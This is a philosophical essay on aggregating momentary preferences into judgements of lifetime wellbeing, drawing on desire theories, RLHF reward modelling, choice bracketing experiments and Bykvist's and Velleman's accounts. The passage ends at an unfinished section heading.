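# How momentary preferences should be aggregated into judgements of long-term wellbeing

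## Choices, preferences and wellbeing, at a time and over a life

How to aggregate momentary preferences is a problem in the philosophy of wellbeing, welfare economics and, more recently, machine learning. People rank options and choose among them at particular times, so anyone who relies mostly on a person's choices to judge how well her life goes needs a rule for turning those choices into a judgement about her life. The rule matters mainly because people's preferences change. People set an alarm at night and resent it in the morning, or spend their twenties on a career they regret at fifty, and an observer then has to decide which of the conflicting attitudes counts, and for what. An economist who values a policy by what people would pay for it makes that decision, knowingly or not, as does an engineer who trains an AI system on records of what people chose.

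### Choosing, preferring, wanting and faring well

A choice is something a person does: she takes one option out of those open to her. A preference is a comparison she makes in her mind, of the form "this rather than that". Not everyone accepts that these are two things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, the economist Paul Samuelson suggested in 1938 that his colleagues define preference by choice and drop the mental state altogether, and some economists still read the theory that way. The trouble is that people have preferences where they have no choice. The holder of a lottery ticket prefers the first prize to the second, and nobody lets her pick. Choices can also mislead about preferences that do exist. Erna, a dinner guest, may have the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing, and out of politeness she takes nothing. Had there been an orange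 as well, she would have taken the apple. An observer who saw only the first choice would conclude that she would rather go without than eat an apple. (One can rescue the ranking by redescribing the option as "taking the last piece of fruit", but that takes knowledge of Erna's mind which her choice did not supply.)

A *momentary preference* is a person's ranking of options at a particular time, whether or not she ever acts on it. A *time-indexed choice* is a choice together with the time she made it.

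A preference compares two or more things, but a desire can be for one thing alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire describes Nora, who desires tea. She tends to make herself a cup, feels the urge for one if she can't have it right away, and keeps thinking about it. None of this requires her to rank tea against anything. A person can also prefer one thing to another without desiring either, as a dental patient might prefer a filling to an extraction. Desire also differs from choice, since Nora may want tea but choose to stay at her desk and finish a letter.

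Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person, as distinct from how admirable or useful it is. People can choose, prefer or desire things that do not improve their wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a blood donor who chooses to give and regards it as a small sacrifice. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that false beliefs lead people to prefer what is worse for them even when they are looking after themselves. For example, someone may prefer the water from a foul well because they don't know it is foul. A desire may also not be about the person who has it. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, observes that a parent may want her child to win an award for the child's sake or for her own, and that only in the second case is it obvious that the award would be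 good for the parent.

### Wellbeing at a time and over a life

*Temporal wellbeing* is how well a person's life is going for her at a given time, and *lifetime wellbeing* is how well her life as a whole goes for her. The two can differ, because a life that was good overall may contain some dreadful years. Philosophers disagree about how they are related, and even about whether both exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Bramble that it is appropriate to assess wellbeing only over a whole life, and a reply by Bradley. It also raises the possibility that the order of events matters, so that two lives with the same total temporal wellbeing could differ in value.

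The distinction between wellbeing at a time and wellbeing over a life matters for choices because each choice is made at a particular time. If Nora chooses a cup of tea at four o'clock, an observer may learn something about her wellbeing at that moment. Whether the observer also learns anything about her wellbeing over her life depends partly on what wellbeing is.

### Three families of theory

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into hedonist theories, desire theories and objective-list theories.

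Hedonism holds that wellbeing consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the value of an experience depends only on its intensity and duration, and a life is better the more pleasantness it holds. A hedonist can therefore judge a life by adding up the value of its moments. But this implies that a barely sentient oyster with faint pleasures would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a flourishing human being who died at eighty. For a hedonist, a choice is evidence of what the chooser *expected* to enjoy, but only if she was seeking enjoyment, and her expectation may have been wrong.

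Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Part of their appeal is that people seem to want more than experiences. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user any experiences she liked, such as the experience of writing a great novel. Many people would refuse to plug in, because they want to actually write the novel. On a desire theory, choices look like very good evidence of what is good for a person, since people tend to choose what they want. Economists had a practical reason to like this view, because they found pleasure hard to measure and choices easy to observe.

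A theory that equates wellbeing with getting what one wants must specify which desires count, and when they must be held. If only present desires count, then an adolescent so furious with his mother that he wants to harm himself to spite her would do best by going ahead, which is absurd. If one instead adds up all the desires a person satisfies over her life, the theory faces Derek Parfit's example of a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for itself every morning. An addict with a free and endless supply satisfies another desire each day, yet it is hard to see why anyone should want to start. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole avoids this problem, since the addict would rather not be an addict. But it has trouble with the case of a young monk, an orphan who has lived in a monastery since childhood and turns down work outside as a cook or a gardener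 with no idea what either life would be like. Perhaps, then, the desires that count are those a person would have with full information. Even so, a brilliant and fully informed mathematician might want above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, and philosophers disagree about whether that is the best life for her. Each amendment answers a real objection but takes the theory further from anything a single choice could reveal. Taking the drug is evidence that the addict craves it this morning, but much weaker evidence of what she wants for her life or would want if she knew more.

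Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On these theories, a choice is evidence of what the chooser thought was worth having, and she can be wrong about that. Some theorists also list autonomy, meaning the informed and reflective running of one's own life. If they are right, choosing for oneself is sometimes part of what makes a life go well, not just evidence of it.

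Satisfying preferences might be what wellbeing *is*, or preferences might be evidence of what is good for a person. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the first view, provided that the preferences rest on accurate information and are reasonably consistent. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, denies that satisfying even well-informed and rational preferences constitutes wellbeing. He favours the second view. Hausman and McPherson, as quoted by Fumagalli, hold that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them if they seek to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do so. Sarch (2015) replies that someone still has to show that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough to serve as this evidence.

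Neither of the two conditions mentions time, though time seems to matter. A person might be an excellent judge of what would make a good evening but a poor judge of what would make a good decade. Her choices would then be much weaker evidence about what makes a good decade, and calling her "a good judge" overall would hide this difference.

### Preference learning in one formula

Preference learning means fitting a numerical objective to human choices, comparisons or ratings. The objective is called a *reward function*, written r, and it gives every option a score. The usual link between scores and choices is a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a person chooses a over b

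P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If a and b have equal scores, the probability of choosing a is one half. If a leads by 1, it is about 73%, and if a leads by 3, about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Nobody observes the scores r, so a learning program starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists have long used the same equation, which they call the binary logit model.

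Two techniques are based on the idea that a reward function underlies what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would best explain a person's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and train the system to produce outputs that score highly.

An early and influential example of the second is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which clip was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. About an hour of such answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. To apply the formula, the researchers scored each clip by adding up the rewards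 at each instant, with equal weight. They acknowledge in a footnote that this could amount to assuming that the human doesn't care when things happen within the clip, and that discounting later instants would also have been reasonable. The difference is negligible for a two-second clip, but adding up instants with equal weight over a life is a contested theory of wellbeing.

The formula also leaves out when the person chose. The r has no subscript for time, so an option has the same score at breakfast and at midnight, this year and in ten years. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the assumption that one reward function yields the right probabilities for every comparison. Applied to a single person, this is the *static-preference assumption*, that one unchanging reward function underlies all her choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*,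 include it among their reasons for thinking that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems.

Suppose that Nora takes coffee over tea every morning and tea over coffee every afternoon, and that someone records twenty of each. The best fit gives the two drinks equal scores. It predicts a coin toss at every hour of the day, which is wrong at every hour of the day. Now suppose that the record holds three mornings for each afternoon. The best fit puts coffee ahead by ln 3, about 1.1, and predicts that Nora will choose coffee 75% of the time. Nora is just as she was. What has changed is the recording schedule, and it now settles how much her mornings count against her afternoons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that when *different people* disagree, this kind of fitting can behave like a hidden social welfare function, that is, an unstated rule for weighing one person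 against another. Nora's case is the same thing inside one person. (Philosophers sometimes speak here of a *self at a time*, which is shorthand for a person as she is at that time and does not mean that she is several people.)

An engineer could repair the example by writing the hour into each option, as in "coffee at eight" and "tea at four". This records when Nora drinks but not when she makes the judgement, and the two times differ whenever someone ranks today what will happen tomorrow or what happened yesterday. A person with present bias, who gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, may rank two options one way a week ahead and reverse the ranking on the day. Adding a time subscript to r would allow for this, but it would produce a separate set of scores for each time, and the formula has no rule for combining them.

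Real data have the same problem. Reinforcement learning developed around fixed rewards, but human preferences constantly drift, as Lambert remarks in *The Nature of Preferences*. They can shift even while a person labels examples in a single session, yet the usual method treats her answers as independent of one another. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), standard reward models cannot adapt to changed preferences without further training.

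In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) used the formula above to produce what they called wellbeing scores. They collected judgements about which of two silent videos, on average about 14 seconds long, was more pleasant. The dataset includes only pairs that nine people judged and on which at least eight agreed. The best model fitted to these judgements ordered 86.7% of the test pairs correctly. A hedonist could accept the label "wellbeing" for those 14 seconds, since on that theory temporal wellbeing consists in pleasantness. A desire theorist or an objective-list theorist would want more information even about the 14 seconds, and no one could infer a viewer's lifetime wellbeing from the scores.

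### The late-night episode

Each night, when an episode of a television series ends, a woman can watch another or go to sleep. Another episode gives her an immediate pleasure of 6 but leaves her tired the next day, which is worth −8 on the same scale. She usually watches, even though each morning she wishes she had slept.

The company that streams the series has a record of what she does at night. If someone had asked her at breakfast what she wanted, her answer would have conflicted with that record. Does how well her week or her life goes depend on the preference she acts on at night, the wish she has in the morning, both, or neither?

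## Narrow and broad constraints on what a choice shows about wellbeing

We need to distinguish three times: the time of the choice, the time of its object (whatever the choice is about), and the time at which the person is better or worse off. The woman in the example chooses at eleven at night to start another episode. What she chooses fills the next hour and leaves her tired the next day. She may fare better or worse in that hour, on that day, or over her life as a whole. The three times coincide when a thirsty person drinks, but they can be decades apart when a 25-year-old picks a pension plan.

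The *narrow constraint* applies only where they coincide. Let W(a, t) stand for a person's wellbeing at time t if she gets a. Then:

If, at t, she picks a over b for t, then W(a, t) ≥ W(b, t).

Here t is a short stretch of time, not an instant, and "for t" means that the options differ only in what happens during t. The conclusion applies only to t, and it is "no lower" rather than "higher" because people also choose between options they are indifferent between.

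Read literally, the rule does not cover the late-night episode, because watching and sleeping also affect the next day differently, but it can be extended. The tiredness counts against watching and she watches anyway, so she would presumably have watched if the next day had been the same either way. If so, the hour itself went no worse for her with the episode than without it. A trip to the dentist is the opposite case, because the patient accepts an unpleasant hour for the sake of her teeth and would stay at home if the drilling did nothing for them. Her choice gives no reason to think that the hour in the chair went well. An observer therefore needs to know whether someone chose in spite of the later consequences or because of them, and a record of choices alone does not include that.

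*Broad constraints* allow conclusions about other times or about the whole life. Let L(A) stand for a person's lifetime wellbeing if she leads life A. The constraint has a weak form and a strong form:

The weak constraint is that if a person prefers A as a whole to B as a whole at every time, both in A and in B, then her long-term wellbeing is higher in A than in B, or L(A) > L(B).

Strong: if she once chooses A over B as a course of life, then L(A) > L(B).

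The weak form mentions both lives because she can lead only one of them, and her preferences may depend on which one she leads. It has no implication for people who change their minds. If a woman picks the stage over law school at twenty but would pick law school at forty, the strong form implies both that the stage is better for her and that law school is. Anyone who defends the strong form therefore has to say which choice counts, and so has to weigh the person's selves at different times against each other.

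"Narrow constraint" and "broad constraint" are convenient labels rather than standard terms. Bykvist (2022) discusses closely related principles under other names in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*. Paul Christiano draws a different distinction, between "narrow" and "ambitious" value learning. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an ambitious system learns what a person wants over the very long term, while a narrow one learns the subgoals she is pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment.

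### What makes a life better and what is a sign of it

One can read each constraint as a claim about what wellbeing is or about what counts as evidence of it. On the *constitutive* reading of the narrow constraint, the woman's hour goes no worse with the episode *because* she prefers it. On the *evidential* reading, her choice is a sign that the hour goes no worse, but the reason might be her pleasure or something else.

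The constraints can also be strict, with no exceptions, or defeasible, holding unless there is a particular reason to set the choice aside, such as ignorance. A strict constraint falsely implies that someone who unknowingly drinks from a foul well instead of a clean one is no worse off for it. A defender could reply that she really chose *clean* water. That may be true, but then her choice is no longer about the water she got, and an observer needs other evidence of how she fared.

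An economist who defines welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, and preferences by what people choose, is committed to the view that choice constitutes welfare, without exception. A more modest view treats choice as evidence of welfare that other facts can defeat. This is much easier to believe, but it needs a list of those defeating facts, and the length of the list determines how useful the constraint is.

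### Four arguments

According to *Which choices merit deference?*, economists have usually justified a tight link between choice and welfare on three grounds: choices reveal preferences people want to satisfy, they are a good proxy for subjective wellbeing, and they deserve respect for the sake of individual sovereignty. Philosophers of wellbeing often start instead from the idea that what is good for a person must engage her.

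According to the argument from preference, a person is better off when she gets what she prefers, and she chooses what she prefers, so she is better off with what she chooses. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, argues that "prefers" changes its meaning between the two premises. He borrows an example from Hausman in which Jill would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. In Fanciullo's terms, Jill has a *genuine* preference for the wine, because it attracts her, and a *behavioural* preference for the water, because that is what she is most motivated to drink given her promise. By definition, people choose what they behaviourally prefer, but getting it need not do them any good. Getting what they genuinely prefer plausibly does them some good, but they often choose something else.

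Jill's case is awkward for the narrow constraint, because her choice, its object and the wellbeing in question all fall within one dinner. She picks the water, though her evening might well have been nicer with the wine. If guilt would have spoiled her evening, the same problem arises with someone who takes on a painful hour so that a stranger doesn't have to. So the constraint needs to cover only choices that people make for their own sake.

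Fanciullo goes further and holds that choice is too weakly connected to genuine preference to count even as evidence of it. That seems too pessimistic for choices about the present. In his everyday examples, going to the dentist and getting up for an early meeting, people put up with something now for the sake of something else, and the narrow constraint already excludes most such choices. He also accepts that someone who takes an addictive drug instead of staying sober is plausibly better off *at that time*, considered in isolation, which is just what the narrow constraint implies. In another of his examples, a prisoner prefers ten minutes of torture to twenty, though getting the ten minutes doesn't make her better off in itself. The constraint is compatible with this, because all that follows from her choice is that ten minutes are no worse than twenty. Nothing follows about how the ten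 minutes compare with an option she didn't know she had, such as a delicious meal.

The argument from engagement goes back to Peter Railton, who wrote in 1986 that what is intrinsically good for a person must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Anything else, he wrote, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call this requirement the *resonance constraint*. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, illustrates it with Ann, who finds her job tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative and toxic, and whose religion only shames her. It would be strange to insist that these things are good for her.

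To reach the narrow constraint from there takes four premises:

1. Nothing is good for a person unless it engages her.
2. Nothing is good for her at a time unless it engages her at that time.
3. What she picks at t, for t, engages her at least as much as what she turns down.
4. If one option for t engages her at least as much as another, it is at least as good for her at t.

Jill is a counterexample to the third premise. The fourth premise goes well beyond anything in Railton's thought. Resonance is a necessary condition, so it rules some things out but does not rank the rest. Two friendships might both engage Ann, and the one she finds less compelling might do her more good.

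Even the first premise is open to dispute. On Dale Dorsey's formulation, a thing is good for someone only if she values it in the right way. Fanciullo objects that infants, cats and dogs can fare well or badly but can't value anything in this sense. He also imagines a person who spends her life eating, dancing, reading and playing, enjoying all of it but never valuing the enjoyment. On Dorsey's formulation, her life would go no better than one spent staring emotionlessly at a wall. Fanciullo's own version requires only some positive feeling in connection with a good. This weaker condition avoids both objections but gives even less support to a ranking.

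It is less clear what resonance would require of a whole life. If a life must engage the person who leads it, then resonance depends on how she feels about A while she is leading it. The broad constraints instead concern how she would rank A against a life she never leads.

According to the argument from knowledge, a person usually knows more about herself than an observer does, so what she chooses for her own sake is evidence of what is good for her. This supports treating her choice only as evidence, which other evidence can outweigh. The support also weakens as the time between the choice and what it concerns grows, because someone who judges an evening well may judge a decade badly. A careers adviser who has watched hundreds of people grow older may know more than she does about her distant future, and some experiences may even be impossible to grasp until one has had them. The argument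 therefore supports the narrow constraint much more than the strong broad one. It gives some support to the weak broad constraint, because a preference that lasts from youth to old age has survived a good deal of learning. But at every one of those times she is leading one life and only imagining the other, so half of the comparison remains guesswork however long she holds the preference.

The final argument appeals to respect. An adult has authority over her own life, and others disregard it when they override her choices for her own good. This probably explains the appeal of the strong broad constraint, since careers and marriages are the choices people most want others to respect. But the argument is about how others should treat her, and one can refuse to take away a man's cigarettes without believing that smoking is good for him. Even if autonomy is itself part of wellbeing, a person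 may gain less from having chosen than she loses by choosing badly.

### Choices made one at a time

People tend to choose without thinking about the rest of their lives, which also makes it difficult to infer something about a life from the choices in it. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) introduced the terms broad and narrow bracketing. A person brackets broadly if she assesses the consequences of many choices together, and narrowly if she makes each choice in isolation. Narrow bracketing is a way of choosing and is distinct from the narrow constraint, which limits what others may infer from a choice. The paper concludes that broad bracketing generally leads to results that the chooser herself considers better, and that people often fail to do it even when they could.

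The best-known demonstration is a pair of decisions that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised in 1981. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) gives a later version with small stakes, in which people see both decisions before making either. One is between a sure gain of $2.40 and a 25% chance of gaining $10. The other is between a sure loss of $7.50 and a 75% chance of losing $10. Many people take the sure gain and gamble on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of gaining $2.40 and a 75% chance of losing $7.60. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of gaining $2.50 and a 75% chance of losing $7.50, which is ten cents better at the same odds. Hardly anyone would choose the worse combination if they saw the two side by side.

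*Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices* (Fallucchi and Kaufmann, 2021) tried to rule out the explanation that people consider choices separately merely to avoid arithmetic, by making the arithmetic trivial. Online workers decoded sequences of letters into numbers for pay. Some chose between totals, for example 15 sequences for $6 or 30 sequences for a higher sum. Others had to do 15 sequences for $2, and chose between no extra sequences for an extra $4 and 15 extra sequences for a higher extra sum. The possible totals were the same. In one comparison, the lowest additional pay for which workers would do the longer job averaged $2.88 when they saw totals and $2.07 when they saw extras. Across comparisons the gap was 13% to 28%. A third group, which saw the same offer of extra work but had no compulsory sequences, averaged $2.31, fairly close to $2.07 even though they faced 15 fewer sequences.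 The workers who saw extras seem to have mostly ignored the work they already had to do.

This rules out any strict rule for inferring wellbeing from choice. At any additional pay between the average figures of $2.07 and $2.88, a worker with those figures accepts the longer job under one wording and refuses it under the other. Under a strict rule, her acceptance means the longer job is no worse for her, and her refusal means it is no better. The longer job would then have to be exactly as good as the shorter one at both $2.20 and $2.70, which is impossible if the extra fifty cents makes her better off.

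Narrow bracketing is common. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, tested for it in risky investments, dividing money between people, and a shopping task. The choices of 40–43% of subjects were consistent with narrow bracketing, and those of 0–16% with broad bracketing. After adjusting for how precise each model's predictions are, they found that narrow bracketing best described 74% of subjects.

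How much harm narrow bracketing does depends on what the choices are about. Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove that narrow and broad bracketing lead to the same choices in every situation only if value is additive, meaning that two bundles together are worth the sum of their separate values. Tiredness isn't additive, since the thirtieth sequence in a task is more tedious than the first, and the fifth late night in a row is worse than a single one. A person can therefore make a reasonable choice every night and end up with a year she would never have picked. It would be wrong to say she chose that year over a better-rested one, because the strong broad constraint applies to choices between courses of life, and most of what people do all day isn't a choice of that kind.

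Choices that people make all at once can also be distorted. *Diversification bias* (1995) compared combined choices with separate ones and attributed the difference partly to bracketing and partly to "time contraction", a tendency to treat long intervals as if they were short. Someone who plans a month of evenings in one sitting may imagine them as closer together than they will be.

### Bykvist's attitude matrix

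Even if a person were informed, rational and choosing for her own sake, her attitudes could differ from one time to another. Bykvist sets out the possibilities in a matrix, where each row is a time at which she holds attitudes and each column is a time those attitudes are about. A positive number means she favours her life at the column's time, a negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is neutral. He assumes that the periods are equally long, that her attitudes stay the same within each period, and that her attitudes at different times are equally rational, informed and autonomous.

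His Case 1 comes from Thomas Nagel. A young woman prefers her adventurous youth to the quiet old age she expects, but once she is old, she prefers the quiet.

| Case 1 | Towards youth | Towards old age |
|---|---|---|
| In youth | 4 | 1 |
| In old age | 1 | 2 |

Bykvist rejects the view that youth is better for her relative to her youthful attitudes and old age better relative to her later ones, because it would leave no answer to whether her life had got better or worse. He proposes looking only at the diagonal from top left to bottom right, a view he calls *diagonalism*. Let u(s, t) be her attitude at time s towards time t. Then a time T is good for her if u(T, T) is positive, bad if it is negative and neutral if it is zero, and T is better for her than T* exactly when u(T, T) > u(T*, T*). In Case 1 youth gets 4 and old age gets 2, so both were good for her, but youth was better.

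Only *synchronic* attitudes, which a person holds at a time towards that same time, count here. *Diachronic* attitudes, which she holds at one time towards another, do not affect her temporal wellbeing, though Bykvist thinks they affect her lifetime wellbeing. He leaves them out for two main reasons. The first is resonance. If a person is indifferent to a period while living through it, the period does not resonate with her, however fondly she looks forward or back to it. The second is Case 2, in which a child is too young to grasp her adult life and the adult is too old to remember her childhood, so both off-diagonal cells are blank. We can still compare how she felt about her childhood as a child with how she feels about adulthood as an adult.

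The obvious complaint is that diagonalism can overrule a preference she has at both times. *Pairwise Dominance* would prevent this: if she prefers T to T* both at T and at T*, then T is better for her than T*. Case 3 is a counterexample to this principle, even though the principle sounds hard to deny.

| Case 3 | Towards T1 | Towards T2 |
|---|---|---|
| At T1 | −2 | −4 |
| At T2 | 4 | 2 |

At T1 she dislikes her life and expects to dislike T2 even more. At T2 she likes her life but likes T1 even more in retrospect. She prefers T1 at both times, so Pairwise Dominance ranks T1 higher. But Diagonalism ranks T2 higher, which seems right because she was unhappy with her life during T1 and is happy with it during T2.

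One might reply that she would stop favouring T1 if she remembered at T2 how much she had hated it. Bykvist agrees that this happens when an attitude is conditional on its own persistence, as when someone favours a future only if she will still favour it then. Ideals are not conditional in this way. For example, he wants to be honest and healthy even in a future in which he has become dishonest and lazy and hates honesty and health.

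Case 4 has three periods.

| Case 4 | Towards T1 | Towards T2 | Towards T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At T1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| At T2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| At T3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

She prefers T1 to T2 at both T1 and T2, T2 to T3 at both T2 and T3, and T3 to T1 at both T3 and T1. By Pairwise Dominance, T1 is better than T2, T2 is better than T3, and T3 is better than T1, so none is best. Her preferences at each time are consistent, so the cycle comes from how the principle combines them. The diagonal values are all 2, which makes the three periods equally good.

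In Case 5, she favours both periods at 20 while at T1 and disfavours both at −20 while at T2. T1 is plainly better for her, although she never prefers it to T2. The case is a counterexample to an even weaker principle, *Comparative Endorsement*, that one time can be better than another only if she prefers it at one of those two times.

These verdicts rest on different assumptions. Case 4 needs only her rankings at each time. Cases 3 and 5 also need a zero point, to distinguish liking one's life from disliking it. Case 1 requires establishing that a young woman's enthusiasm is stronger than an old woman's contentment, which is much harder. Choices can't establish this, because a person at one time does not choose between her own attitude and the attitude she will have in forty years. At best, choices supply the order of the numbers within a row. The narrow constraint requires less than diagonalism,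 because it compares two options for the same time by her ranking at that time, which takes neither a zero point nor a common scale.

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, objects that diagonalism conflates two questions. She imagines a woman who owns a watch and a ring all her life. When young she values the watch at 10 and the ring at −5, and when old she values them at −3 and 7. One can sensibly ask how well her possessions suit her while she is young (10 − 5 = 5), or how good the watch is for her over her life (10 − 3 = 7). Moreno argues that one can likewise ask how well *off* a person is during a period, by adding up a row of the matrix, or how good the period is *for* her, by adding up a column, and that the diagonal answers neither question.

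Moreno explains that it looks right anyway because many attitudes to other times are merely counterfactual. A young woman who loves grapes, and knows that she will come to dislike them, probably doesn't care whether her older self has grapes. She only means that she would enjoy some now. If all her attitudes to other times are like that, only the diagonal matters. But if she does care what will happen when she is old, Moreno finds it arbitrary to ignore that in judging how well off she is when young.

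Of Moreno's two questions, the narrow constraint is defensible as a claim about how well off a person is at a time, but not as a claim about how good that time is for her overall. If two options for a summer differ only in what happens that summer, swapping one for the other changes a single entry in that summer's row, so the option she favours more at the time leaves her better off then. But suppose that at twenty she rates a summer of hitchhiking at 5 and a summer at home at 3, and that at fifty, looking back, she would rate them at −4 and 1. She picks hitchhiking, but the column totals, which measure how good the summer is for her overall, are 1 for hitchhiking and 4 for staying at home.

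### Preferences between whole lives

The cases above compare periods within one life, while the broad constraints compare one life with another. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) compares lives using a similar matrix, with possible lives in place of times.

One of Bykvist's examples is a problem for the strong form. A philosopher can take a job in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler, and he will come to prefer whichever life he leads. If his choice is what makes a life better, then Oxford is better if he picks Oxford and fiddling is better if he picks fiddling. He can't decide by first finding out which is better, because the answer depends on what he decides. Bykvist raises this objection against the view that a person's actual preferences settle which life is best for him, and it applies at least as well to choices. It doesn't affect the evidential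 reading, on which choosing Oxford is only a sign that Oxford suits him.

The weak form is more plausible, since it applies only when a person's preference never wavers. But it conflicts with another natural way of judging lives. For example, a translator could spend her working life compiling a dictionary of a dying language (life A) or in a pleasant office job (life B). Each life has two halves, and the numbers are her ratings of each half while she lives it.

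| | First half | Second half | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the dictionary | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B: the office | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In each half, she would pick the office if she considered only that half, because dictionary work is dull. Yet in both halves, whichever life she is leading, she prefers A as a whole, because she wants the dictionary to exist and to have written it herself. The narrow constraint implies that neither half goes worse for her in B than in A. If we add up the halves, B is at least as good as A, and on the ratings it is better by 2. The weak broad constraint implies that A is better.

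The conflict doesn't depend on these numbers. It arises for any way of combining moments, not just addition, if we assume that a life that is no worse at any time can't be worse as a whole. Avoiding the conflict means giving up either that assumption, the narrow constraint or the weak broad constraint.

Bykvist would give up the weak broad constraint. He formulates nearly the same principle, under the name *Dominance*, for people whose attitudes stay constant within each life, and gives a counterexample. If a woman led the first of two lives, she would feel neutral about it (0) and dislike the second (−2). If she led the second, she would favour it (6) but favour the first even more (8). She would prefer the first life whichever she led, but she would be glad to be leading the second and only neutral about leading the first. Dominance also produces cycles, as Pairwise Dominance does. Suppose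 she would rank three lives C, A, B if she led A; A, B, C if she led B; and B, C, A if she led C. Then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Counting only the preferences she would have in all three lives would stop the cycle, but Bykvist sees no reason why her attitudes in a third life should affect a comparison of the other two.

Bykvist's replacement is diagonalism for lives, which compares how the translator would feel about A as a whole if she led A with how she would feel about B as a whole if she led B. This does not settle her case, because her ratings of the two halves do not determine those attitudes. She might favour the dictionary life at 9 while leading it and the office life at 5 while leading that. A would then be better on Bykvist's view too, even though every part of B is more agreeable to live through. So someone who drops the weak broad constraint,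 for the good reasons Bykvist gives, may still find that the life with the lower sum is best for the translator.

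## From good moments to a good life

The translator's case is difficult because both halves of her life would go better in the office, yet she prefers the dictionary life as a whole. Anyone who thinks that the halves settle the matter is probably relying on the *additive view*, on which lifetime wellbeing is the sum of a person's wellbeing at each moment. If W(t) is her wellbeing at time t, then

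L = W(1) + W(2) + … + W(n).

On a graph of her wellbeing against her age, L is the area under the curve. In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble names the hedonists Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley as the leading defenders of this view. The view is attractively simple, because improving a moment improves the life by the same amount whenever that moment comes, and an observer who knew how every moment went would need no other information to judge how well the life went.

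### Two lives with the same total

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two lives. One begins with deprivation and a troubled youth, and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and slides through a disastrous middle age into misery. Nothing prevents the totals from being equal, as in this example with invented numbers:

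| | Childhood | Early adulthood | Middle age | Old age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving life | −3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Declining life | 4 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

The additive view implies that the lives are equally good. Velleman thinks most people would call the improving life better. His argument requires only that this opinion be reasonable, because the additive view rules it out in advance.

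A defender of addition can reply that readers don't hold the moments equal. They may assume that misery is worse at seventy than at seven. They may also think of later effects: someone who looks back on a hard youth from a comfortable old age can enjoy having come through it, while someone who has lost everything also has regrets. The numbers in the table already include all this, but readers can easily count it again. Mariqueo-Russell's *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* reports Feldman's related point that many people prefer lives that improve, so an upward course may be good for its effects without being good in itself.

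Velleman answers that people wouldn't explain their preference in these ways. They would just say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. This is fairly weak evidence, since people can be wrong about why they prefer something. He also argues that if wellbeing were additive, a happy childhood would be like money in the bank, and someone reading a biography could think after a few chapters that its subject was "fifteen years to the good". That does sound odd, but an additivist also believes that fifteen wretched years are a loss that later happiness can make up for but not undo, which sounds less odd.

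In Velleman's best cases, even the order of good and bad times is the same in both lives. Suppose a woman has ten unhappy years of marriage followed by lasting contentment. In one version she divorces and remarries, and regards the ten years as wasted. In the other the marriage matures, and she regards them as the foundation of her happiness. She is equally well off on each day in both versions, but he thinks the second life is better because what happened later changed what the bad years meant. If he is right, no formula based only on levels of wellbeing and their order can give the value of a life. That would also rule out Michael Slote's proposal to give extra weight to a person's prime.

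The woman who wrote off ten years could, it seems, be just as content as stipulated, because people do say quite cheerfully that their first marriage was a waste of time. An additivist will suspect that she must be a little less content. If we accept the stipulation, that leaves a real disagreement about whether a life can be better in a way that makes no difference to any moment in it.

Velleman compares wellbeing at a moment to financial wellbeing. We judge someone's finances without asking how her money interacts with her health, so we can't find out how she is doing overall by adding a financial score to a medical one. Likewise, we judge a moment without asking how it interacts with earlier and later events, so we can't find out how well her life is going by adding up its moments. In his view, she has interests both in how each moment goes and in how her life goes as a whole, and neither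 kind automatically overrides the other.

### The addict's mornings

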